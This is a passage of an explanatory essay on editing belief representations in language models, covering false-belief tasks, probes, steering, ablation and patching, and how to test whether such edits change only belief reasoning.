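# Do edits to belief representations in language models change only reasoning about beliefs?

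## False-belief stories and the editing of belief directions

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, to oneself and others. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested it with the false-belief task. In this task, a character in a story misses a change in the world, and the right answer to a question about the story is the character's outdated belief. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) retell the best-known version in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. Sally puts a sandwich on the table and leaves the room, Anne moves it under the couch, and the experimenter asks where the sandwich is and where Sally will look for it. Someone who answers "under the couch" to the first question and "on the table" to the second has distinguished Sally's belief from the facts.

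Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, now answer many such stories correctly, so researchers have looked inside them for whatever encodes the character's belief and tried to edit it. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) changed two models' answers about characters' beliefs by pushing the models' internal activity along certain directions. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, did the same with a simpler method in models of several sizes. A separate question is whether such an edit changes only the answers about beliefs or also impairs the model's ability to track where objects are, what happened and in what order.

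### One story and its control

Both studies took their stories from BigToM, a benchmark of 5,000 test items that Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). Every item comes from a template with slots for the setting, the character's desire, perception and belief, an event that changes the situation, and whether the character notices that event. GPT-4 filled the slots for 200 stories, and the researchers assembled each story into 25 conditions by choosing which sentences to include.

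One story concerns Noor, a barista whose customer wants oat milk in a cappuccino. Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy elsewhere, a coworker who missed the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The false-belief story ends with "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk." The true-belief control, in which her belief is correct, ends with "Noor sees her coworker swapping the milk." The two stories are otherwise identical in the version that Zhu and colleagues used.

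A model has to keep track of four things here: the original state (oat milk in the pitcher), the change (the coworker's swap), who saw the change (given in the last sentence), and what the question is about (Noor's belief or the pitcher's contents). Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk in one story and almond milk in the other, but it holds almond milk in both. Time also matters because, as Bortoletto and colleagues point out, a statement can be true at the start of a story and false at its end.

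BigToM asks three kinds of question, and the differences between them matter later for judging edits. "Forward belief" questions tell the model what Noor saw and ask what she believes. "Forward action" questions ask what she will do, which also depends on what she wants. "Backward belief" questions give her action and ask what belief explains it. These are hard even for people, who got 72% of the false-belief versions right.

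The control also catches models that ignore the swap. Such a model would answer "oat" in both stories, which is correct only in the false-belief one. Gandhi and colleagues therefore count a false-belief answer as a success only if the model also passes the control. Even then, a model may be right for the wrong reasons. Hu and colleagues give the example of a fork that someone moves from the kitchen to the bedroom while its owner is away. A model could predict that the owner will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens.

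### Residual stream, heads, units and weights

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list that can contain thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of its starting value and the results of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The stream only carries the results of earlier layers to later ones.

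Attention heads move information between tokens. For the token at position i, a head gives each token up to that point a weight A_ij, transforms the tokens' vectors x_j, and adds their weighted sum to the stream:

output_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

For instance, at the last token of Noor's story, a head could bring in information from "oat" or "does not see". Other layers, called MLP layers, work on each token separately and consist of many artificial neurons. Below, "unit" means a single number in one of these vectors, such as the output of one neuron.

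The matrices W_O and W_V are weights, which are numbers that the model learns in training and then uses unchanged for every text. Activations are the values it computes anew for each text. An edit to activations therefore lasts for one run, while an edit to weights affects everything the model processes until someone undoes it.

Researchers often look for directions in the residual stream rather than single entries, because the entries have no special status. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same outputs. Elhage and colleagues note that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by about a hundred to one. Different pieces of information therefore probably have to share dimensions, and overlapping directions are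 hard to edit one at a time.

### Finding a belief direction

One way to get a belief direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the entries of an activation. The usual form is logistic regression:

ŷ = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts w and b so that the predictions ŷ fit the labels. The vector w is the direction. Moving x along it raises the predicted probability that the label is "true".

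Zhu and colleagues gave the model a story followed by a bare statement about the pitcher, recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, and fitted a probe to each head. Every pairing has two labels, one for Noor and one for an all-knowing observer whom they call the oracle:

| Story | Statement: the pitcher contains | True for Noor | True for the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | yes | yes |
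| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | no | no |
| Noor does not see the swap | almond milk | no | yes |
| Noor does not see the swap | oat milk | yes | no |

The oracle's label follows from the statement alone, since "almond" is true and "oat" false in both stories. Noor's label is more demanding because it depends on both the statement and the last sentence of the story, and a linear probe can find it only where the model has already combined the two. Zhu and colleagues also trained a probe with four classes, one for each row, and steered the models with the direction for the bottom row (true for Noor, false for the oracle).

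Probes with many parameters can fit chance patterns in the data. Bortoletto and colleagues used probes with up to 16,385 parameters for the largest model in their study. To check for this problem, they trained the same probes on randomly shuffled labels, and those probes did no better than chance.

The other common method needs no classifier. Take two sets of prompts, one with the property of interest and one without, and subtract the average activations:

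d = (1/N) Σ x⁺ − (1/M) Σ x⁻

Bortoletto and colleagues built their steering vectors by pairing each story with a right and a wrong belief statement and averaging the differences. On a 70-billion-parameter model this took 80 vectors, one per layer, whereas the method of Zhu and colleagues would have needed 5,120 probes. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, subtracted the average for true-belief controls from the average for false-belief stories. A mean difference need not give the same vector as logistic regression. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the mean difference depends only on the centres of the two groups, while logistic regression uses every example to find the best dividing line.

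Neither method shows that the model uses the direction. A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a layer, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classes as evidence of association. Some other feature in an earlier layer could cause both the activation and the answer. Researchers have to change the activation to learn whether the answer changes as a result.

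### Four kinds of edit

Suppose a toy activation has two entries, x = (2, 1), and d = (0.6, 0.8) is a unit vector, meaning its length is 1. The component of x along d is x·d = 2(0.6) + 1(0.8) = 2.

| Edit | Formula | Edited activation | Component along d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Steering, with β = 3 | x′ = x + βd | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |
| Removing the direction | x′ = x − (x·d)d | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
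| Zeroing the first unit | x′₁ = 0 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| Patching from a run with activation (−1, 3) | x′ = x_source | (−1, 3) | 1.8 |

Steering adds the same vector to the activation for every text. Removal subtracts however much of d the activation contains, so the component along d becomes zero for every text. Zeroing a unit is less precise. In the example, it leaves some of d in place, and it also changes everything else that depends on that unit.

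Steering along a belief direction d can also change other information in the model. If another direction e encodes, say, where the milk is, steering along d changes the component along e by β(d·e). Unless the two directions are orthogonal, this change grows with β, the size of the edit. Even if they are orthogonal, later layers can mix the information they encode.

Edit strengths are hard to compare across studies. Zhu and colleagues steered selected heads, scaled each head's edit by how much its activations normally vary along the direction, and searched over strengths and numbers of heads. Bortoletto and colleagues added their vector to the residual stream at every token after the prompt. In Sahin and colleagues' head-steering experiments, a strength of 1 equals the average difference between the two sets of prompts.

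Removing a direction and zeroing a unit are both forms of ablation. Zero is an arbitrary value, though, and if a unit is never near zero in normal use, setting it to zero may disrupt later layers. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, warns that zeroing puts activations outside their normal range by construction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to substitute the unit's average over a dataset.

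Patching avoids much of this trouble because the replacement value comes from a real run. For Noor's story, a researcher runs the model on the true-belief control and saves an activation, such as the output of one head at the last token. The researcher then runs the model on the false-belief story, replaces the same activation with the saved one, lets the remaining layers finish, and checks whether the answer moves from "oat" towards "almond". The researcher then repeats this for the next head.

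A patch can also replace only part of an activation. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) describe a case in which a model is given a text saying that Anna believes a cup is blue, and it answers "blue". When they replace only one small slice of the activation with the same slice from a matching text about a red cup, the answer becomes "red". If the slice is a single direction d, the patched activation is x′ = x + ((x_source − x)·d)d.

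Researchers usually measure the movement in logits, the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens. For the patch into Noor's false-belief story, the measure is the change, from before the patch to after it, in the logit of "almond" minus the logit of "oat". A positive result is a shift towards "almond", even if the model's top answer stays the same.

### Sufficiency, necessity and mediation

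Patching can test whether an activation is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour, depending on which run the activation is copied from. Suppose the behaviour to explain is the outdated answer, "oat". If copying an activation from the false-belief run into the control run produces "oat", the activation was sufficient for that answer in that setting. If copying an activation from the control run into the false-belief run removes the answer "oat", the activation it replaced was necessary. Similarly, steering that produces an answer is evidence of sufficiency, and ablation that removes one is evidence of necessity.

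Heimersheim and Nanda use a small example to show that a component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Suppose the behaviour depends on a component C, which is active only when A and B both are. Breaking A then stops the behaviour, but if both are broken, restoring A alone does not bring it back. If C instead needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough, but breaking A alone has no effect because B still activates C. Real models contain similar backups. Some attention heads do little until an experimenter disables another head, and then partly take over its function. An ablation without effect is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

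A head mediates the effect of the last sentence of Noor's story on the answer if the effect passes through that head. Patching the head's output tests whether the effect can pass through it, but not whether the head acts on the answer directly or through later components. To distinguish these cases, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, which changes what one component receives from another and leaves all other connections unchanged.

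All of these results have been shown only for the prompts in the experiment. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, an intervention supports the claim that editing a particular part of the model changes its behaviour under the tested conditions. It does not establish that the edited part is the only mechanism, or that it would work the same way elsewhere. Patching also misses any component that does not respond to the difference between the two prompts. For example, a patch between Noor's two stories would miss a component that represents the fact that there is a pitcher with milk in it, because that fact is the same in both.

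### What else changes along with the belief

Belief directions also depend on the chosen contrast, and this is harder to fix for them. Sahin and colleagues use a story in which Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and its owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. In the control, Alice watches the owner move the truck before driving on. The two stories differ in Alice's belief, but also in the order of events, what she saw, and the right answer, which is Elm Avenue in the first story and Juniper Lane in the control. A direction computed from this contrast could encode any of these differences, or a mixture.

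Noor's stories are better matched because the events come in the same order. But whether the character sees the change still varies with the right answer, and only one of the two stories contains the word "not". The steering direction of Zhu and colleagues is based on the bottom row of the table above, where the character has always missed the change and the statement always names the original state. The four-way probe has to distinguish that row from the other three, which rules out the simplest explanations. The direction could still represent "a statement that was true earlier in a story with a missed event" without representing a belief.

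Swapping the two locations, so that both stories have the same right answer, helps only partly. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that their belief stories always mention the outdated location first, so an encoding of "outdated" would look the same as an encoding of "first-mentioned". Joshi and colleagues use sentiment and topic to illustrate the general rule that if two properties always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can recover either one separately.

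Better stories can break some of these links. Steele and colleagues shuffle the order of clauses independently of who saw what, and report accuracy separately for each order. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 87% on their visibility task, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which action came last, so it relied partly on word order. Where the model has to infer a belief from what a character saw, or report a false one, they also include two colours in the text so that a model cannot succeed by copying the only one mentioned. BigToM also has controls in which a musician starts to play instead of a coworker swapping the milk, and Noor either notices or does not. Her belief about the pitcher is the same either way, so a direction that separates these two stories tracks what she noticed rather than what she thinks is in the pitcher.

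When results from the stories fit several explanations, other questions can sometimes distinguish between them. Suppose that steering changes the model's answer about Noor's belief from "almond" to "oat" in the control story. The direction could encode her belief, or it could favour whichever milk the text mentions first. If it favours the first milk mentioned, steering would also push the model towards "oat" when the question is what the pitcher contains now.

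## What makes an intervention specific to belief

An edit is specific to belief if it changes what the model attributes to a character, along with whatever depends on that attribution, and leaves the rest of the model's reading of the story as it was. Take the true-belief control for the Sally story, in which Sally puts a sandwich on the table and then watches Anne move it under the couch. When a researcher asks where Sally thinks the sandwich is, the model answers "under the couch". The researcher then edits the model's activations, and the answer becomes "on the table". Four terms describe what may have happened:

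- An on-target effect is a change in the answers about Sally's belief, beyond the change that a control edit makes. The control edit has the same size and acts at the same place, but uses a random, shuffled or otherwise irrelevant direction or set of units.
- A downstream consequence is a change elsewhere that ought to follow if Sally now thinks the sandwich is on the table, such as her walking to the table to get it.
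- An off-target effect is a change, again beyond that of the control edit, in an output that should stay the same, such as the answer about where the sandwich really is.
- Specificity is the degree to which an edit has on-target effects and downstream consequences without off-target effects.

An edit that changes nothing has no off-target effects, but it is not specific either, because it misses its target.

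The term "specific" comes from an older discussion in the philosophy of biology. Woodward (2010), in *Causation in biology*, connects the specificity of a cause with two ideas. The first is the philosopher David Lewis's notion of "influence", which concerns how finely changes in a cause control changes in its effect. A radio's tuning dial has much more influence over what the radio plays than its power switch does. The second is the ideal of a cause with a single effect. Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, treats these as separate concepts that need separate measures. A belief edit can have either property without the other. For example, patching might give a researcher fine control over whether Sally believes the sandwich is on the table, in the fridge or in the drawer, but also change where the model places the sandwich itself each time.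 The definition above is mostly about having a single effect.

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues add in *Measuring causal specificity* that a cause's specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states the cause can take. A finding that an edit to a model is specific therefore covers only the range of edits and stories that the researchers tried.

### Sorting the test questions

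The causal structure of the story determines which answers should change. Events, and what Sally sees of them, cause her belief. Her belief and desires together cause what she does, says and feels. An edit that changes only her belief should therefore change answers about the belief and its effects, but not answers about its causes or anything unrelated to it.

| Question | Before the edit | If only Sally's belief changes | Group |
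|---|---|---|---|
| Where does Sally think the sandwich is? | under the couch | on the table | target |
| Where will Sally look for it? | under the couch | on the table | downstream consequence |
| Where will Sally tell a friend to find it? | under the couch | on the table | downstream consequence |
| Where is the sandwich? | under the couch | under the couch | should not change |
| Where was it before Anne moved it? | on the table | on the table | should not change |
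| Who handled the sandwich first? | Sally | Sally | should not change |
| Where does Anne think it is? | under the couch | under the couch | should not change |
| Is it "Sally look" or "Sally looks"? | looks | looks | should not change |

The two consequences depend on assumptions that the story should state. Sally will go to the table only if she wants the sandwich, and she will send her friend there only if she is honest. The intervention should not change Anne's beliefs about Sally. Anne knows that Sally watched the move, so she should still think that Sally knows where the sandwich is, even though this is now false.

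The choice of starting story also matters. In the true-belief control, an edit that merely favours the word "table" can be detected because it also changes the model's answer about where the sandwich is. Suppose the researcher had instead started from the false-belief story, in which Sally misses the move, and had pushed her belief from the table to the couch. An edit that merely favoured the word "couch" would pass most of the test, because the sandwich really is under the couch and the model's answer about its location would stay the same.

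The question of whether Sally saw the move is harder to classify. Strictly, changing her belief does not change the past, so the answer should still be yes. But a reader who learns that Sally thinks the sandwich is on the table would reasonably infer that she missed the move, and a model could make the same inference. Reporting such questions separately is fairer than counting a changed answer as damage.

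Story continuations cause a similar difficulty on a larger scale. Without the edit, Sally reaches under the couch and eats. With it, she walks to the table, finds it empty and perhaps calls for Anne. Almost every word differs, and a measure of textual similarity would count all of it as a side effect, although each step follows from the new belief. A more useful check is whether the continuation preserves facts that were already settled when Sally set off, such as the sandwich being under the couch. If she picks up the sandwich from the table, the edit has changed the world of the story rather than just her belief.

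The question "Why is Sally surprised?" combines several groups. In the false-belief story, she is surprised because she expected the sandwich to be on the table and it was gone. If an edit gives her the correct belief and the story has not yet mentioned any surprise, the model should predict none, which is a downstream consequence. If the text has already stated that she gasped at the empty table, the gasp is an event and should stay, but the explanation for it should change. It helps to split the question into "Was the table empty?", whose answer should stay the same after the edit, and "What did Sally expect to find?", whose answer should change.

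In some stories, the plot depends on a character's false belief. Sally, who wrongly believes there is a sandwich on the table, promises it to a guest and leads the guest to the empty table, and the two quarrel. If an edit corrects her belief after the model has read this, the promise and the quarrel remain in the text, but her belief no longer explains them. The continuation may then be less coherent because the model is using the corrected belief. A lower coherence score would be a side effect only if the drop were larger than the contradiction alone would cause.

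To find out how much that is, a researcher can change the text instead of the activations, for example by adding that Sally has forgotten the move and believes the sandwich is on the table. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse*, made a similar comparison on tasks that didn't involve beliefs. Their model, Qwen3.5-27B, had to select the cheapest option that met a rule about times or permissions. They trained edits to make it select as if a different condition held, and in one version of the experiment correct selections rose from 35 to 119 out of 128. When they asked separately whether particular options were eligible, the edited model gave exactly the same answers as the unedited one, with 24 of 128 correct under the new condition. The model got 96 right when they stated the new condition in the text, so it could work out which options were eligible, but the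 edit did not make it do so. After they reassigned the facts among the options, the edited model also chose a formerly correct option 33 times, compared with 6 times without the edit, so the edit had partly taught it to prefer certain answers.

### Scoring each family of questions

Questions that should behave alike, such as all those about an object's real location, form a family. For each family k, the effect of a belief edit is

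E_k = (change under the belief edit) − (change under a control edit of equal size)

The change can be measured, for example, in the percentage of "on the table" answers or in the logit of "table" minus the logit of "couch". Subtracting the control's change removes the effect that any disturbance of that size would have had.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed early on how much this can matter. They removed grammatical information from the final representations of BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words. To do this, they trained a linear classifier to predict a property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. The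 last column below applies the formula to their results.

| Removed property | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal | E (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | −5.3 |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | −44.2 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | −27.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | −9.4 |
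| Phrase beginnings | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | +0.5 |

Removing grammatical relations caused the largest drop, 87 points, but random removal did almost as much harm. BERT's vectors have only 768 entries, so either edit destroyed nearly everything in them. The edit was too large for the comparison to work, so the small E in that row does not mean that grammatical relations are unimportant to BERT. An E near zero can mean that neither edit did anything or that both did great damage, so researchers should report the two changes as well as their difference.

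Averages can hide side effects in another way. Suppose an edit pushes half of the location answers towards the table and half towards the couch. The average change is zero, although the model now misplaces objects everywhere. For families that should not change, it is safer to measure how far the model's predictions move in any direction. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of the next token before the edit, P, and after it, P*:

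D = Σ_w P(w) log(P(w) / P*(w))

The sum runs over all tokens w, and D is zero only if the edit leaves every probability unchanged. E_k is the divergence under the belief edit minus the divergence under the control edit.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, also recommend comparing an edited model's answers with those it gave before the edit, rather than with an answer key, as is common. They sampled 2,000 questions from a dataset often used to check edits for side effects. An unedited Llama 3 model agreed with the key on only about a third of them, and matched its wording exactly in just 0.5% of those cases. A researcher using such a key would mistake many of the model's old errors and paraphrases for damage caused by the edit.

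A single ratio of on-target to off-target effects can hide differences between edits, as the three invented examples below show. Each edit changes the belief answers by 40 points and the four families that should not change by an average of 10 points, so all three have a ratio of 4.

| Family | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally's belief | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Where Sally will look | 40 | 40 | 0 |
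| Real location | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Order of events | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Anne's belief | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Grammar | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Edit A changes the attributed belief and slightly disturbs everything else, which a weaker edit might fix. Edit B changes the model's answers about where the sandwich is as well as where Sally believes it is, so it probably acts on locations in general or on the answer word, and weakening it would not help. Edit C changes the model's answers about what Sally believes but not its predictions of what she will do.

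Similar combined scores can hide different failures. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained separate classifiers to check what an edit had done inside BERT. They measured completeness (how fully the edit changed the target property) and selectivity (how little it changed another property), then took the harmonic mean of the two. One method scored 0.73 for completeness and 0.39 for selectivity, and another scored 0.33 and 0.78. Their combined scores were similar, at 0.51 and 0.46, although the first method disturbed the other property and the second mostly failed to change the target. For every method, selectivity fell once the edit became strong enough.

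### Side effects of editing facts

Researchers who edit a model's factual knowledge have dealt with side effects for longer than those who edit beliefs, and their early tests were too easy to pass. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced ROME, a method that inserts a fact into a model by changing the weights of one MLP layer. Meng and colleagues first checked for side effects by asking the edited model about one unrelated fact per edit. The unedited model got 24.2% of these right, and models edited with any of seven methods got between 23.2% and 24.9% right. Meng and colleagues concluded that the test was insensitive, because an edit is most likely to affect closely related subjects.

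"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduced CounterFact, a dataset that pairs every edit with neighbouring facts. If the edit changes one person's native language from French to English, the neighbours are other native speakers of French. Ordinary fine-tuning of the model GPT-J inserted the new fact every time, but the share of neighbouring facts for which the model still preferred the true answer fell from 83% to 10%. With ROME, the paper's own editing method, it was 79%. For an edit to one character's belief about where a sandwich is, the neighbours include the sandwich's real location and another character's belief about it. Checking that the model can still name the capital of France would be an insensitive test, because that fact is unrelated to the edit.

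Even neighbouring questions are too easy a test when the prompt does not mention the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues put the edited statement before each neighbouring question. The score of GPT-J edited with ROME fell from 79% to 33%, while the unedited model's fell from 83% to 63%, so the gap between them grew from 4 points to 30. In one of their illustrations, a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome said that Obama was born in Rome after the prompt mentioned the Louvre. Tests of belief edits should likewise include questions about the same character and the same object, in a prompt that mentions the belief.

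These tests covered what should stay the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) added tests of what should change. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Prince should also become that brother's sibling. Because Prince founded Paisley Park Records, the model's answer to "Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records?" should change too. His mother and existing siblings should stay the same. The editing methods it tested often inserted the new fact but failed to update what followed from it. Newer results on this benchmark show again why separate scores are useful. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), edits to ordinary language models scored 0.41 to 0.65 on leaving the subject's other attributes alone, but a perfect 1.00 on keeping existing items in a list, such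 as the siblings Prince already had.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, applied the same pair of demands to activations. The model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the researcher patches in one feature, such as a small set of directions, from a text about Tokyo. If the feature encodes the continent, the answer should become "Asia". With the same patch, "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French". The score for an attribute is the average of two percentages:

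Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

Cause is the share of cases in which the target attribute takes the new value, and Iso is the share in which the other attributes keep their old values. Patching in the whole activation, which makes no attempt to separate the attributes, scored about 40% on the model Llama2-7B. The best method, which searched for features that changed the target attribute while preserving the others, reached 60% on unseen entities and 66% on new prompt wordings.

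A search for belief directions could likewise reward directions that change the belief answers and keep the location answers. But the location questions would then be part of the training, so the researchers would need other families of questions to test for side effects. Some attributes may also be impossible to separate. Huang and colleagues could separate a city's language from its continent but not from its country, and all five supervised methods they tried had trouble with the same pairs.

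### Properties that are easily confused with specificity

A probe may be able to decode a belief from an activation even if no edit can change that belief alone. The model may not even use the decoded information. In Elazar and colleagues' experiment, a probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% by guessing, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy.

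A probe can score well and still reveal little about the representation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to recognise parts of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word had a random but fixed label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so most of its success could have come from memorising words. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. Canby and colleagues use the term for the side effects of an edit, so a probe can be highly selective in Hewitt and Liang's sense and still yield a direction that has many side effects when a researcher steers with it.

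*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes the control task because a random label is still a function of the word, so the task is easy for any probe that can read the word's identity well from the representation. More recent work designs the control around a known confounder. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) might have relied on an activation's position in the chain of reasoning, so one of the controls gave all activations at the same position the same random label. A similar control for belief probes would use labels that depend only on which location the story mentions first.

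Necessity and sufficiency describe how a component affects one behaviour, whereas specificity also depends on how it affects every other behaviour. Replacing every activation in the model with those from another story is sufficient to change the answer about Sally's belief, but it changes every other answer too. An edit can also generalize to new belief tasks without being specific to belief. For example, a direction that favours whichever location came first would work on stories about sandwiches, food trucks and cappuccinos. Conversely, an edit might be specific to belief but work only in stories about food.

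### From changed answers to a belief-specific representation

Researchers who edit a representation R and see the false-belief answers change may want to conclude that R is specific to belief. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Editing R changes the model's answers about what characters believe.
2. A control edit of equal size changes those answers less.
3. The answers change because R encodes what the character believes, and not for some other reason, such as a preference for the earlier location.
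4. The edit does not change answers that are independent of the belief.
5. All of this holds for stories other than those the researchers used to find R.

Belief questions and a control edit can establish the first two premises, and new belief stories can extend them. The fourth premise, by its content, needs off-target evidence, and so does the third. As in Noor's story, a direction that only makes the model more likely to choose the first option mentioned would change the answers about what Sally thinks, where she will look and where she will send her friend. More questions of this kind would not expose the mistake, but a question about the sandwich's real location could.

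*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that, in general, when an edit may have caused collateral damage, it is hard to attribute a change in behaviour to the property the researcher meant to edit. It can also help to test consequences of the belief that require different answer words. For example, "Will Sally be surprised if she finds the table empty?" requires a yes or no, so a preference for the word "table" would not produce the right answer.

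Even if the real-location answers stay the same, answers to the belief question may be easier to disrupt. The belief question requires the model to track two locations and who saw what, while the other requires only the latest location, so slight damage of any kind could affect the belief answers first. When a brain injury impairs one ability and spares another, neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation, which a difference in difficulty alone might explain. They put more trust in a double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the reverse pattern. In the best-known example, Henry Molaison could repeat a short string of digits but could not form lasting new memories of events, while a patient known as K.F. could hold only a digit or two in mind but learned new material normally.

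For a language model, the reverse pattern would be an edit that changes the model's answer about where the sandwich is but not its answer about where Sally thinks it is. In the false-belief story, an edit might erase the model's record of Anne's move. The model would then answer "the table" when asked where the sandwich is and, as before, when asked where Sally thinks it is. If another edit changed only the answer about Sally's belief, it would be hard to explain both results by one question being harder than the other. Some edits to object tracking should change the belief too. For example, an edit that erases the fact that the sandwich was ever on the table also erases what Sally believes.

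### Whether belief can be separated from its parts

This dependence is the basis of an objection to the whole standard. A model may have no representation that serves only belief. To work out that Sally thinks the sandwich is on the table, it could recall an earlier state of an object, keep track of who was present, and link a piece of information to a person. It would need the same general abilities to answer what the table looked like that morning or who was in the room. Elazar and colleagues similarly consider it unclear whether models represent parts of speech separately from a text's other properties. If reasoning about beliefs relies on shared abilities, editing any of them will also affect other kinds of reasoning. On this view, requiring strict specificity would mean rejecting a correct account of how the model attributes beliefs.

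The objection succeeds against an all-or-nothing standard, but specificity comes in degrees and can hold at one level of the model and not at another. An attention head might carry information about both beliefs and objects, so that ablating it disturbs both, while changing one direction in its output affects only the beliefs. Or the model might have no head or direction specific to belief, but combine general parts in a particular way only when a question concerns someone's mind, which would make the combined computation specific to belief.

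An experiment by Sun and Kazakov suggests how to test for specificity in the use of shared information. Each of their texts described two permission profiles and stated which one was active. They patched an early layer to change the permissions of one profile. When that profile was active, the patch changed the model's judgment about an option in 50 of 64 cases. When the other profile was active, it made the judgment wrong in 1 of 64. Both versions of the text contained the information, but it affected the judgment almost only where it was relevant. The patch also reduced correct answers about options that were ineligible under either setting from 120 to 115 out of 128. A comparable experiment on belief would patch the record of the sandwich's earlier location and check whether this affects answers about Sally, who missed the move, but not answers about Anne. Correct answers alone would not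 be enough, since a model can reach them without working out what Sally believes.

Even if specificity comes in degrees, some patterns of side effects still count against an edit being specific to belief. If belief has general parts, researchers can predict before running an edit what else it should affect. For example, if the shared part is a memory for earlier locations, the edit should also affect the answer to "Where was the sandwich before Anne moved it?" but not grammar or recall of Anne's name. If grammar suffers as much as the memory question, the edit has probably just damaged the model.

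## Steering belief directions: effects across belief questions

Researchers usually steer a model along a belief direction to improve its accuracy on false-belief questions. The easiest side effect to check for is lower accuracy on the true-belief controls, because these use the same stories and questions. Zhu and colleagues measured this in Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. They steered the model in three directions based on their probes for the character (the protagonist) and the oracle. As a control, they also steered it in random directions in the same kind of attention heads. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

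| Direction | Forward belief, true / false | Forward action, true / false | Backward belief, true / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 95 / 33 | 92 / 30 | 91 / 22 |
| Random | 97 / 33 | 92 / 29 | 91 / 19 |
| Towards "true for the protagonist" | 96 / 30 | 91 / 30 | 90 / 22 |
| Away from "true for the oracle" | 84 / 49 | 93 / 29 | 50 / 37 |
| Towards "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle" | 85 / 66 | 88 / 41 | 61 / 44 |

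The combined direction in the last row comes from the four-way probe. On forward belief questions, it raised false-belief accuracy from 33% to 66% and lowered true-belief accuracy from 95% to 85%. On backward belief questions, false-belief accuracy rose by 22 points, but true-belief accuracy fell by 30. Random edits changed no score by more than 3 points. However, they may not have been quite the same size as the other edits, because Zhu and colleagues scaled each edit by the activations' normal variation along its direction, which differs between directions.

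For Mistral-7B, they chose to edit 16 heads because that number gave the steadiest results. As they increased the strength of the edits, false-belief accuracy on forward belief questions kept rising while true-belief accuracy declined. They fitted a separate probe for each of the three tasks. When they reused the forward belief direction on backward belief questions, true-belief accuracy fell from 91% to 73%, and false-belief accuracy rose from 22% to 38%.

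Whether the loss on the controls is a side effect depends on what the edit is meant to do. If it is meant to make the model treat Noor as mistaken, answering "oat" after she has watched the swap is the intended result. But Zhu and colleagues conclude that steering improves the model's theory of mind overall. A model that became better at following Noor's perspective would still answer "almond" in the control, so the loss is a side effect if the aim is to improve theory of mind.

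### A preference for the outdated answer

The edit could produce the same pattern through a much simpler change, by making the model more inclined to answer as if the character had missed the event. That would raise false-belief accuracy and lower true-belief accuracy without improving how the model works out what each character knows.

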